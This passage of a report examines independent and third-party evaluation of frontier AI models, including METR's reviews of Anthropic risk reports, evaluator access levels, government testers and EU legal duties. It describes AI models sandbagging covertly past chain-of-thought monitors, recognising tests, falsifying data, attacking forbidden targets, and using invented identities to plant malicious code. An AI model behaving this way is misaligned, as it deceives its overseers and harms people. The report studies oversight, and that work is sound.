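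The index has a clear advantage over the system cards because the companies did not choose its reviewers, but its evidence is much weaker. The reviewers worked from public documents, benchmark results and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered, and they ran no dangerous-capability tests of their own. A low grade may mean that a company tests badly or that it publishes little. A high grade for a detailed system card does not show that the card's results are correct. Evidence collection ended on 3 June, before OpenAI's pauses and the release of Mythos 5.1.

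The grading is also hard to check. Each reviewer could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see whether a C+ reflects agreement or an average of an A and a D. The Institute also campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it is not a neutral party. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the Institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the Institute organised. Both fall under information sharing, so they affect the overall grades but not the risk assessment grades.

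### The case for testing in-house

The best argument for letting developers test their own models is that they have more access than outsiders. Their staff can examine a model at several points during training, remove its refusals, read the logs of colleagues who are trying it out, and stop a training run if something looks wrong. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 before its release, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic edit the published summary, and did not try to verify compliance with any threshold. But developers decide how much access outsiders get, so a company that gives them ten days cannot fairly cite the shallowness of their work as a reason to rely on its own.

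Outside review may also be too slow for the pace of AI releases. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks. The new US body for pathogen research has 90 days to review a single proposal, so reviewers on that timetable would still have been examining the first model when the third came out. This counts against outside review only if someone needs a new model every few weeks. Virologists waited three years for the government to finish its review of gain-of-function research, which disrupted their work, but nobody concluded that they should have reviewed themselves.

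The argument that developers have the expertise to test their own models is stronger for AI than for biology. The people who trained a model probably know best how to get good performance out of it, and a clumsy outside test could make it seem safer than it is. But much of the biological knowledge behind Anthropic's tests came from other organisations. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped develop all three automated CB-1 tests. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, worked on two computational tests for CB-2, one of which 57 skilled people had also attempted. Anthropic still chose these partners, decided how to use their results and made the final judgement.

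In-house testers sometimes report unwelcome findings. In August Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The Mythos 5.1 card also reports that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and may be harder to monitor. A company that cared only about appearances could have left these findings out, but publishing them does not show that Anthropic included everything.

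Secrecy is the last reason, and the hardest to dismiss. A full account of how a model helped an expert towards a weapon might help someone build one. Anthropic publishes its rating scales and scores but not the dangerous scenarios, and it redacts parts of its risk reports, so readers have to trust its description of the most important evidence. The danger is a good reason to keep details from the public, but not from every outsider. Anthropic accepted this distinction when it let METR see examples it had removed from the public version of its August risk report.

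## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's reviewers read the full version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, including passages withheld from the public. On 20 October they published their review of the report's section on misalignment. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they did not think it had made an adequate case for this.

### What Anthropic claimed

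The 186-page risk report covered the models that Anthropic had by 15 July 2026, including Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable, unreleased system called Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) focused mainly on Model 2. The section that METR reviewed explained why Anthropic now rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low", though the company thought the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating.

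A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Whether a catastrophe is likely also depends on what the model tends to do and on what would stop it, and no single test measures all three. Anthropic therefore had to argue for its rating, and Anthropic divided the argument into eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.
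2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about should do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed, and that affects a model's behaviour in most situations, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed, and that appears only in particular contexts, should do little harm.
5. If a model did act on known or context-dependent misalignment, something would probably prevent a catastrophe.
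6. If the misalignment were hidden and pervasive, something would be "somewhat likely" to prevent one.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could arise.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

Anthropic supported the third claim with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, how it had trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. It judged that each kind alone made hidden, pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that all four together made it "very unlikely".

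Combining evidence in this way works if the pieces are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with even odds on hidden misalignment and that each piece of evidence divides the odds by three. Four independent pieces bring the odds down to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. If a shared flaw means all four amount to one piece, the odds fall only to 1 to 3, or 25%.

One limitation Anthropic named in its analysis is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If models behave well because they know they are being tested, both the earlier models' record and the current models' results could look better than they should.

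The section also includes a review by Claude, the family of models being assessed. Claude might catch a mistake in the assessment's reasoning, but its approval offers little reassurance to a reader who doubts that Claude is trustworthy.

### Why the argument leans on capability

Evidence about ability is easier to interpret than evidence about motives. If a model keeps failing at a task despite thorough elicitation, it probably can't do the task. It could be failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but doing so consistently without being detected would take considerable skill. Good behaviour is more ambiguous, since a misaligned model that understood its situation would also have a reason to behave well.

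Outsiders can also check a model's abilities themselves. In its work on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) drew on its own measurements of the model's time horizon, as it had measured for several earlier Claude models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes about half the time. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a model's aims are safe.

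The drawback is that this kind of reassurance is temporary. When a model is safe because it can't do much harm, its developer learns little about whether the next one will be safe.

### What METR's reviewers saw and concluded

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight". They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could spot a weak inference in it but could not find evidence that Anthropic had left out. They had no equivalent of the repeat readings that engineers took at factories in Gujarat.

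Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. After hearing Anthropic's comments, the reviewers made only small changes to wording and method and did not change their conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have been detected. Examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

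In an earlier risk report, on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had said that its general approach was to redact text that would make misuse easier, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. These are reasonable grounds. But in August, some of the redacted text affected how safe the company looked, and the public version was more reassuring than the full one, whether or not anyone at Anthropic intended this.

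The review also came late, 67 days after the risk report. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which METR had no power to delay. A harsher verdict on the July models would have reached the public after their successors were in use.

### Accepting a conclusion but not the argument for it

METR had taken a similar position in May, when it reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. But METR accepted the conclusion because it had since run its own evaluations of the model, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field.

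In October the reviewers had no fresh evidence of this kind in front of them, and they relied on one part of Anthropic's argument much more than the others. A simple formula shows why this matters:

P(catastrophe) = P(C) × P(M given C) × P(F given C and M)

C means the model can cause a catastrophe, M that it is misaligned in a way that would lead it to do so, and F that every safeguard fails. The numbers in the table are invented. The company and the reviewer agree about C but differ about everything else.

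| | P(C) | P(M given C) | P(F given C and M) | P(catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, current model | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Reviewer, current model | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Company, future model | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Reviewer, future model | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 in 10 |

METR and Anthropic might both call the current risk low, though Kent's objection to Brookhaven's one-in-10,000 bound would apply to METR's figure. If a model is certainly able to cause a catastrophe, METR puts the chance of one at one in ten, while Anthropic puts it at one in 1,000. METR did agree with Anthropic earlier, but that agreement was not an endorsement of Anthropic's methods.

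The report should not convey confidence that the evidence cannot support, even if METR's standard is impossible to meet because nobody knows how to rule out misalignment with confidence. A developer that cannot show its next model to be well aligned needs some other reason to think it safe.

### What the earlier reviews changed

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the company's first report of this kind. It assessed the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025, as practice for possible future obligations under the company's safety framework. It found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned models acting on their own would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Two Anthropic staff members reviewed the report, and so did METR.

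METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is based on unredacted drafts and interviews with staff. Anthropic and METR both revised their texts during the review. METR agreed with the report's conclusion and judged that the redactions were justified on balance, which is useful to readers who cannot see the redacted text.

The next review, in March 2026, covered a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR read five passages that the public could not, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR (2026) published two reviews, one of the 11 February version and one of the 3 March version. METR said it expected the public report to be updated to match the later version.

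In May, METR made a more basic criticism of Anthropic's reliance on a survey of 16 of its own staff about their use of the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Its earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like this. The sample size alone was a serious limit, because even if all 16 people had given the same answer, up to about 17% of similar staff could still have disagreed with them, at the usual 95% confidence level.

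The reviewers also found that Anthropic's summary counted one missing answer as a "no", which an outsider with only the summary could not have caught. They objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation of research, since AI might substantially speed up AI research, and add to the danger, well before it could automate all of it. They recommended larger, better-designed surveys and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

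METR also assessed the changes Anthropic planned to make to the public report in response to the review process. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviews had led to corrections, but better wording could not make up for a survey that was too limited.

| Review | Subject | Non-public material METR used |
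|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts and staff interviews |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Five redacted passages and answers to questions |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Extra documents, some from an earlier review |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in the July 2026 models | The internal risk report only |

METR had less information about misalignment in October 2026 than a year earlier, although Anthropic now rated the risk higher. METR may have been short of time, since it was also preparing a much larger study of Anthropic's research.

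### Money, friendships and access

METR asks the public for donations. METR (2026) states that it evaluated Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, so Anthropic had no fee to withhold. Donations don't rule out a conflict of interest, because a donor may own shares in an AI company. In September, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

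Personal ties are a more obvious concern. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered the title's question with "No." He quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. He wrote that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and that METR would probably have to do the same under those rules. He also argued that METR had too few people for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had.

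The October review is some evidence against the first charge, since reviewers who wanted to please Anthropic would hardly have called its report "far from adequate". It is weaker evidence about the veto. If Anthropic had blocked a review, the public might never have heard of it, so we can't tell from the published ones how the company would treat a verdict that threatened a release. All of METR's known reviews of these reports either agreed that the risk was low or very low, or at least have not led Anthropic to stop anything.

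His point about revocable access is harder to answer. METR can do this work only if developers give it access, and no law obliges Anthropic to invite it back. The hope of reappointment seems to have influenced the Italian auditors that Vannutelli studied. METR's staff may be more principled than those auditors, but outsiders cannot test this, and a developer could replace them with a friendlier reviewer.

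### Anthropic's response and the first high-access review

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the October review. Five days before the review, it had announced a change to METR's terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It also set out conditions for independence, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Jurkovic and colleagues had started work before the announcement and did not have the access it described.

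Under the new arrangement, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave up its veto. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories that it sets in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

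Anthropic compared the six METR employees to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But those regulators can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

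On 5 November METR published two documents from a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had seen the private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. That disagreement is more specific than anything in the public findings of the October review.

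Readers could see little of the evidence behind METR's review. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, since helping competitors move faster could add to the risk. Redaction had been less of a problem in the spring, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

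Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had explained in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), why such losses matter. She argued that outside scientists should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one. She also thought talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims was premature, because most were too vague to verify.

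By that standard the November assessment fell well short, even though METR had seen far more than in October. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. It also said that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from this study, which is much broader than the categories announced three weeks earlier. The study may have begun under older terms, in which case METR's next report will be the first test of the new ones.

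## Outside testers invited by AI developers

Third-party assessors are people or bodies outside the developer that test a model or check the developer's claims. Most test the model itself, usually in the last days or weeks before release, rather than reviewing a written argument as METR did in October. Developers invite private firms, non-profits, government institutes, individual experts and occasionally other developers.

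### Who selects, pays and approves publication

Apollo Research, a London group that tests whether models deceive people, is a typical private assessor. OpenAI sets out its terms for such groups in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It offers to pay all its assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline the payment. It says payment never depends on the results.

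Assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, its confidential information includes the terms of the contract and anything an assessor creates or discovers by using an unreleased model. The assessor needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5, a condition that applied to no other report on METR's website at the time. Lawyers might reasonably check a report for trade secrets, but the job of communications staff is to protect the company's reputation.

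Subject experts have less control over what the public reads. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only version (one without refusals). The experts scored how much the model would help a novice compared with someone like themselves, and OpenAI reported the results.

OpenAI has also asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat its tests. Before it released gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify, its staff trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it. Few outside groups had the resources to repeat that work, so assessors spent several weeks critiquing it. OpenAI published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

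Developers rarely test each other's models, but in the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their findings that August. A rival has a commercial reason to look hard for faults, though two companies that expect to test each other again may both be lenient. Microsoft's red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, tested GPT-5, but Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so it is hardly a rival.

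| Tester | Who selects | Who pays | Usual terms | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private assessor | Developer | Developer, unless the assessor declines | Contract with a non-disclosure clause | Developer summarises; assessor may publish more with approval |
| Subject expert | Developer | Developer | Contract with a non-disclosure clause | Developer |
| Government institute | Government picks the staff; developer decides whether to let them in | Taxpayers | Voluntary agreement | Both, usually after the developer's review |
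| Another developer | The two companies agree | Each company, for its own tests | Mutual agreement | Each company, in the 2025 exchange |

### Three levels of access

Developers may invite outside testers to do anything from sending prompts for a few days to closely studying the model's internal workings. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time.

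Outside testers can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and lets the tester train the model further on chosen data. With white-box access, the tester can see and change all of the model's internal activity.

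The information testers receive may cover the training data, the tools and instructions the released model will have, the company's own test results, and its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three levels.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without refusals or filters | Outline of training topics; brief statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
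| AL2 | Grey-box | Detailed account of how the company tested the model | At least 20 working days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days | Releases that depend on the test results |

The 20 days come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum the code requires and think developers could already offer AL2. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a model that its developer keeps private.

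Outside testing has often fallen short even of AL1. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, a minimal disclosure about its own tests.

More of one kind of access only partly makes up for less of another. A tester who can see the model's word probabilities needs fewer runs to reach a precise estimate, which saves time. But a tester with three days still cannot read a thousand pages of internal reports, and even a complete description of the training data may not reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger.

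### How thin access produces false negatives

A false negative is a test result that misses an ability or behaviour the model has. Several results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show how this can happen.

Refusals are the simplest cause. Astra scored 63% on a set of 60 questions about the practical knowledge needed to create a biological threat, while the experts scored 80%. But it had refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The model's real ability probably lies between the two figures. A tester who had only the refusing version and counted refusals as wrong would have placed Astra below the experts.

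Too few runs can also hide rare behaviour. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. At that rate, the chance that a tester who could afford only 100 runs would see no falsification at all is

(1 − 0.0017)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 84%.

More runs do not help if the model is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of them for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. Although the experiment does not show that Astra sandbags unprompted, it shows that reading the chain of thought, a form of access outside testers have fought for, may no longer be enough. Charnock and colleagues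 suggest that measuring a model's internal activity could help, but this requires deeper access than testers normally get.

### Four outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, after deciding that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The system card summarises tests by several outside groups, including these four.

| Tester | What it had | What it found |
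|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | A near-final version for three days, with the chain of thought for two | Far less falsified data than from GPT-5.6 Sol, but no substantial evidence about alignment either way |
| UK AISI | The raw chain of thought and limited time | Attacks on forbidden targets in simulations; no sabotage of safety research |
| SecureBio | Pre-release and helpful-only versions, with filters off | Its highest score yet on a virology test; other results mixed |
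| Irregular, a security firm | Sealed test environments without internet access | 86 of 226 hacking challenges solved, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol; no success against fully hardened targets |

Apollo's result looked good for Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified data in 36 of 100 runs of the same task, about 200 times Astra's rate. But at the highest reasoning setting, about half of Astra's samples included a remark that it was being evaluated. Apollo also considered low rates of misbehaviour over so short a period weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere, a caveat that OpenAI published.

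AISI put Astra in simulations of difficult hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules more clearly put the internet off limits, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the environment was fake, and AISI could not tell how much this explained the attacks. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card.

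OpenAI wrote in the overview at the front of the card that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, but left out that AISI, a government tester, had watched Astra attack forbidden targets. Both findings can be true, since a model may improve and still behave badly, but anyone who read only the overview would have learned only of the improvement.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI's own staff got a more alarming result than Irregular did. They gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents and had it attack a widely used browser. After 29 hours it broke into a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. The Critical threshold concerns attacks on hardened systems. Irregular found no such attacks, which by itself would have suggested that Astra fell short of the threshold. The two groups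 used different targets and methods, so their results are not strictly comparable, but they do support the developers' argument that insiders can get more out of a model. In this case, the insiders also reported a result that obliged the company to add safeguards.

The public knows of the four tests mainly through OpenAI's summaries. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI agrees on the wording with assessors but has the final say on what goes into a system card. The Astra card includes some unwelcome details, such as AISI's statement that it could not complete some of its tests of whether the model can evade monitoring. Readers cannot tell from the card whether OpenAI refused to print anything worse. Assessors can sometimes publish more elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* gave a fuller account of that model's deceptions, including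 false measurements submitted to auditors, but Apollo does not appear to have published a similar account of Astra.

### How the terms differed between companies

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute used public documents and a company survey to compare eight developers' arrangements for outside testing. The length of Anthropic's testing period below comes from Charnock and colleagues.

| Company and model | Named testers | Deepest access | Longest period | Who could publish |
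|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI, Apollo | Pre-release snapshots | A week or less | Testers, after company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR and two government institutes | Helpful-only version | Two to three weeks | Testers, with approval for unreleased models |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Filters off | Three to five weeks | Company staff wrote the reports |
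| xAI, Grok 4 | None | Helpful-only version | More than five weeks | Testers, after company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government academy | Helpful-only version | Not stated | Testers, without approval, after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | No outside testing mentioned | | | |

xAI gave its testers the most time, five weeks, or 25 working days. Yet two months later Charnock and colleagues, using public information, found that no frontier company appeared to have given testers more than 20. xAI did not name its testers, so nobody could check with them. Google DeepMind paid its unnamed testers and let them choose their own methods, but its own staff rated the severity of what they found.

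OpenAI had the longest list of testers, but they finished after GPT-5 was in wide use inside the company. Testing before public release can therefore come too late to prevent harm that a model might do on its developer's own systems. OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass alignment tests before its staff can use them widely, though it runs these tests itself.

The 2026 documents show uneven progress in the time and access given to outside testers. METR had ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5, up from a week with Sonnet 4.5 but only half of what the European code suggests. Apollo had just three days with Astra. AISI's access to OpenAI's models improved. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research, and had the full chain of thought for Anthropic's models but not for GPT-5. With Astra, AISI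 could read the raw reasoning.

### The developers' case for limits

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are large AI developers, says outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" a company's own safety work. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three uses for them: confirming the developer's results, testing the model by different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. The Forum thinks assessors should receive only the information they need, and points out that few organisations can do the work both rigorously and securely.

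It also suggests that a developer's own staff could do the second kind of assessment if they were independent enough of the teams that normally test the models. Such staff might well bring fresh ideas, but they would not meet GAO's standard for independence.

The strongest reason to limit testers' access is security. Charnock and colleagues, who favour wider access, accept that a tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, or leak a method for getting past a safeguard. Access to a model's word probabilities can reveal its size and design. An assessor who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

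They think developers can probably manage these risks with measures that other industries already use. A tester can study a model while it stays on the company's servers, through an account that expires and records every action, or work in a supervised room. Company staff have to set up these controls and answer the testers' questions just as a release date approaches, but this extra work does not explain every limit on testing. Giving testers a few more days with a model they can already use would add little to the danger of a leak, although it might delay a launch.

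### What AISI found in Claude Mythos 5

Testing can also do harm directly. In the summer of 2026 AISI reported that models had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the actions. In one case an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept it. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, adds that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

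Anthropic acknowledged that the model's behaviour and failures in security controls had both contributed to the episode. It paused some outside cybersecurity tests and tightened containment. The episode is a fair reason to supervise outside testers more closely, but also a good reason to have them, since an outside body revealed behaviour that the developer had not reported.

Anthropic later found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. If Anthropic alone had studied the question, the public might have heard only one explanation.

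AISI also used what it had learned from such incidents to test another company's model, Astra. It based its simulated hacking exercises on recent attacks by models on real open-source projects. A tester that works with several developers can pass on this kind of warning, which is a benefit of the leakage that companies worry about.

### Whether government testers are more independent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It does not depend on any developer for income, and the government hires its staff, so a company cannot replace a strict examiner with a lenient one. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and has the same advantages. Governments may also have classified knowledge about weapons that private assessors lack.

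But a company can still refuse to let AISI in. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before the release on 1 September, a few weeks after the report on Mythos 5. The *Financial Times*, as relayed by TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, reported that this was the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received Mythos 5.1. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that both companies would withhold new models, which would be Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

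Anthropic gave no public explanation for the decision, and there is no direct evidence that it was punishing an awkward examiner, though the timing invites that suspicion. It had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations because of the model's abilities in hacking and biology, and UK officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American companies. That does not fully explain the decision, because AISI had been able to test Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted in a similar way. AISI could now study the underlying model only through Fable 5.1, the public version, with its safeguards on and too late to influence the release.

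Even when a company invites AISI to test a model, AISI may not see the version the company releases. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's protections against misuse for hacking, but that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. The public's only assurance that the fix worked came from OpenAI and testers it had hired.

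CAISI has a stronger position with American companies, for reasons that have little to do with scientific independence. An executive order of June 2026 lets the US government preview some models, on a "voluntary" basis, before any other partner sees them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that a classified threshold determines which models qualify. Ten days after the order, the government issued a directive against Anthropic, and *Lawfare* reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models until July. After this, developers may not feel free to decline a voluntary test.

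A government that can get its testers access to models can also tell them what to look for. Both institutes had "AI Safety Institute" in their names until 2025, when their governments dropped the word "safety" and narrowed their focus to security and, in the American case, standards and competitiveness. The academy that tested Z.ai's model answers to China's industry ministry, which also promotes the country's AI companies. Such testers receive no fee, but their superiors still want the industry to succeed.

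Ministers and officials may also keep results secret for their own reasons. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that organisations from the American left and right jointly asked the administration to publish its AI security framework, which it had declined to do. While the threshold for testing stays classified, outsiders who learn that the government did not test a model cannot tell whether officials thought it harmless or had another reason to let it through.

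## Legal duties and audit proposals for AI developers

Most outside testers work at the developer's invitation, but lawmakers have begun to make parts of this arrangement mandatory. A law can require a developer to publish its safety policies and results, to be truthful about them, or to let outsiders review them. Under the first two requirements, the developer still judges its own models. Of the three laws below, only the European one comes with an expectation of outside review, which is set out in a voluntary code.

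| Law | Duty to publish | Duty to be truthful | Duty to accept outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | Summaries for the public where necessary; full reports for the regulator | Fines for misleading the regulator | Outside evaluators under the code, with two exceptions; the regulator can also run its own evaluations |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | None, but reports must disclose how far outsiders were involved |
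| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California, plus filings with the state | Much as in California | None |

### When the European code requires outside evaluators

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to health, safety or society. The requirement to involve outsiders comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), not the Act itself. Companies can follow the code or show that they comply with the Act in another way (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) noted that many developers had signed the code, but that Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

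Signatories must assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company's own staff must test the model, and qualified "independent external evaluators" must also test it unless one of two exceptions applies.

The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the model must score no higher than the old one on light benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The developer makes this comparison itself. The older model must have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025, or have completed the full risk assessment. A model that skipped part of the assessment apparently cannot be used for the next comparison.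 This should prevent the gradual increase in risk that can occur when a company compares each new model only with the last one.

The second exception applies if a developer searches early and still fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A developer that uses this exception can still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exception applies regardless of why nobody suitable took the job, so a company that offered unattractive terms could use it.

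The developer also decides, at least at first, whether an evaluator is qualified. Evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. They must also have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A single fee probably does not create dependence, but a small organisation that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet this requirement.

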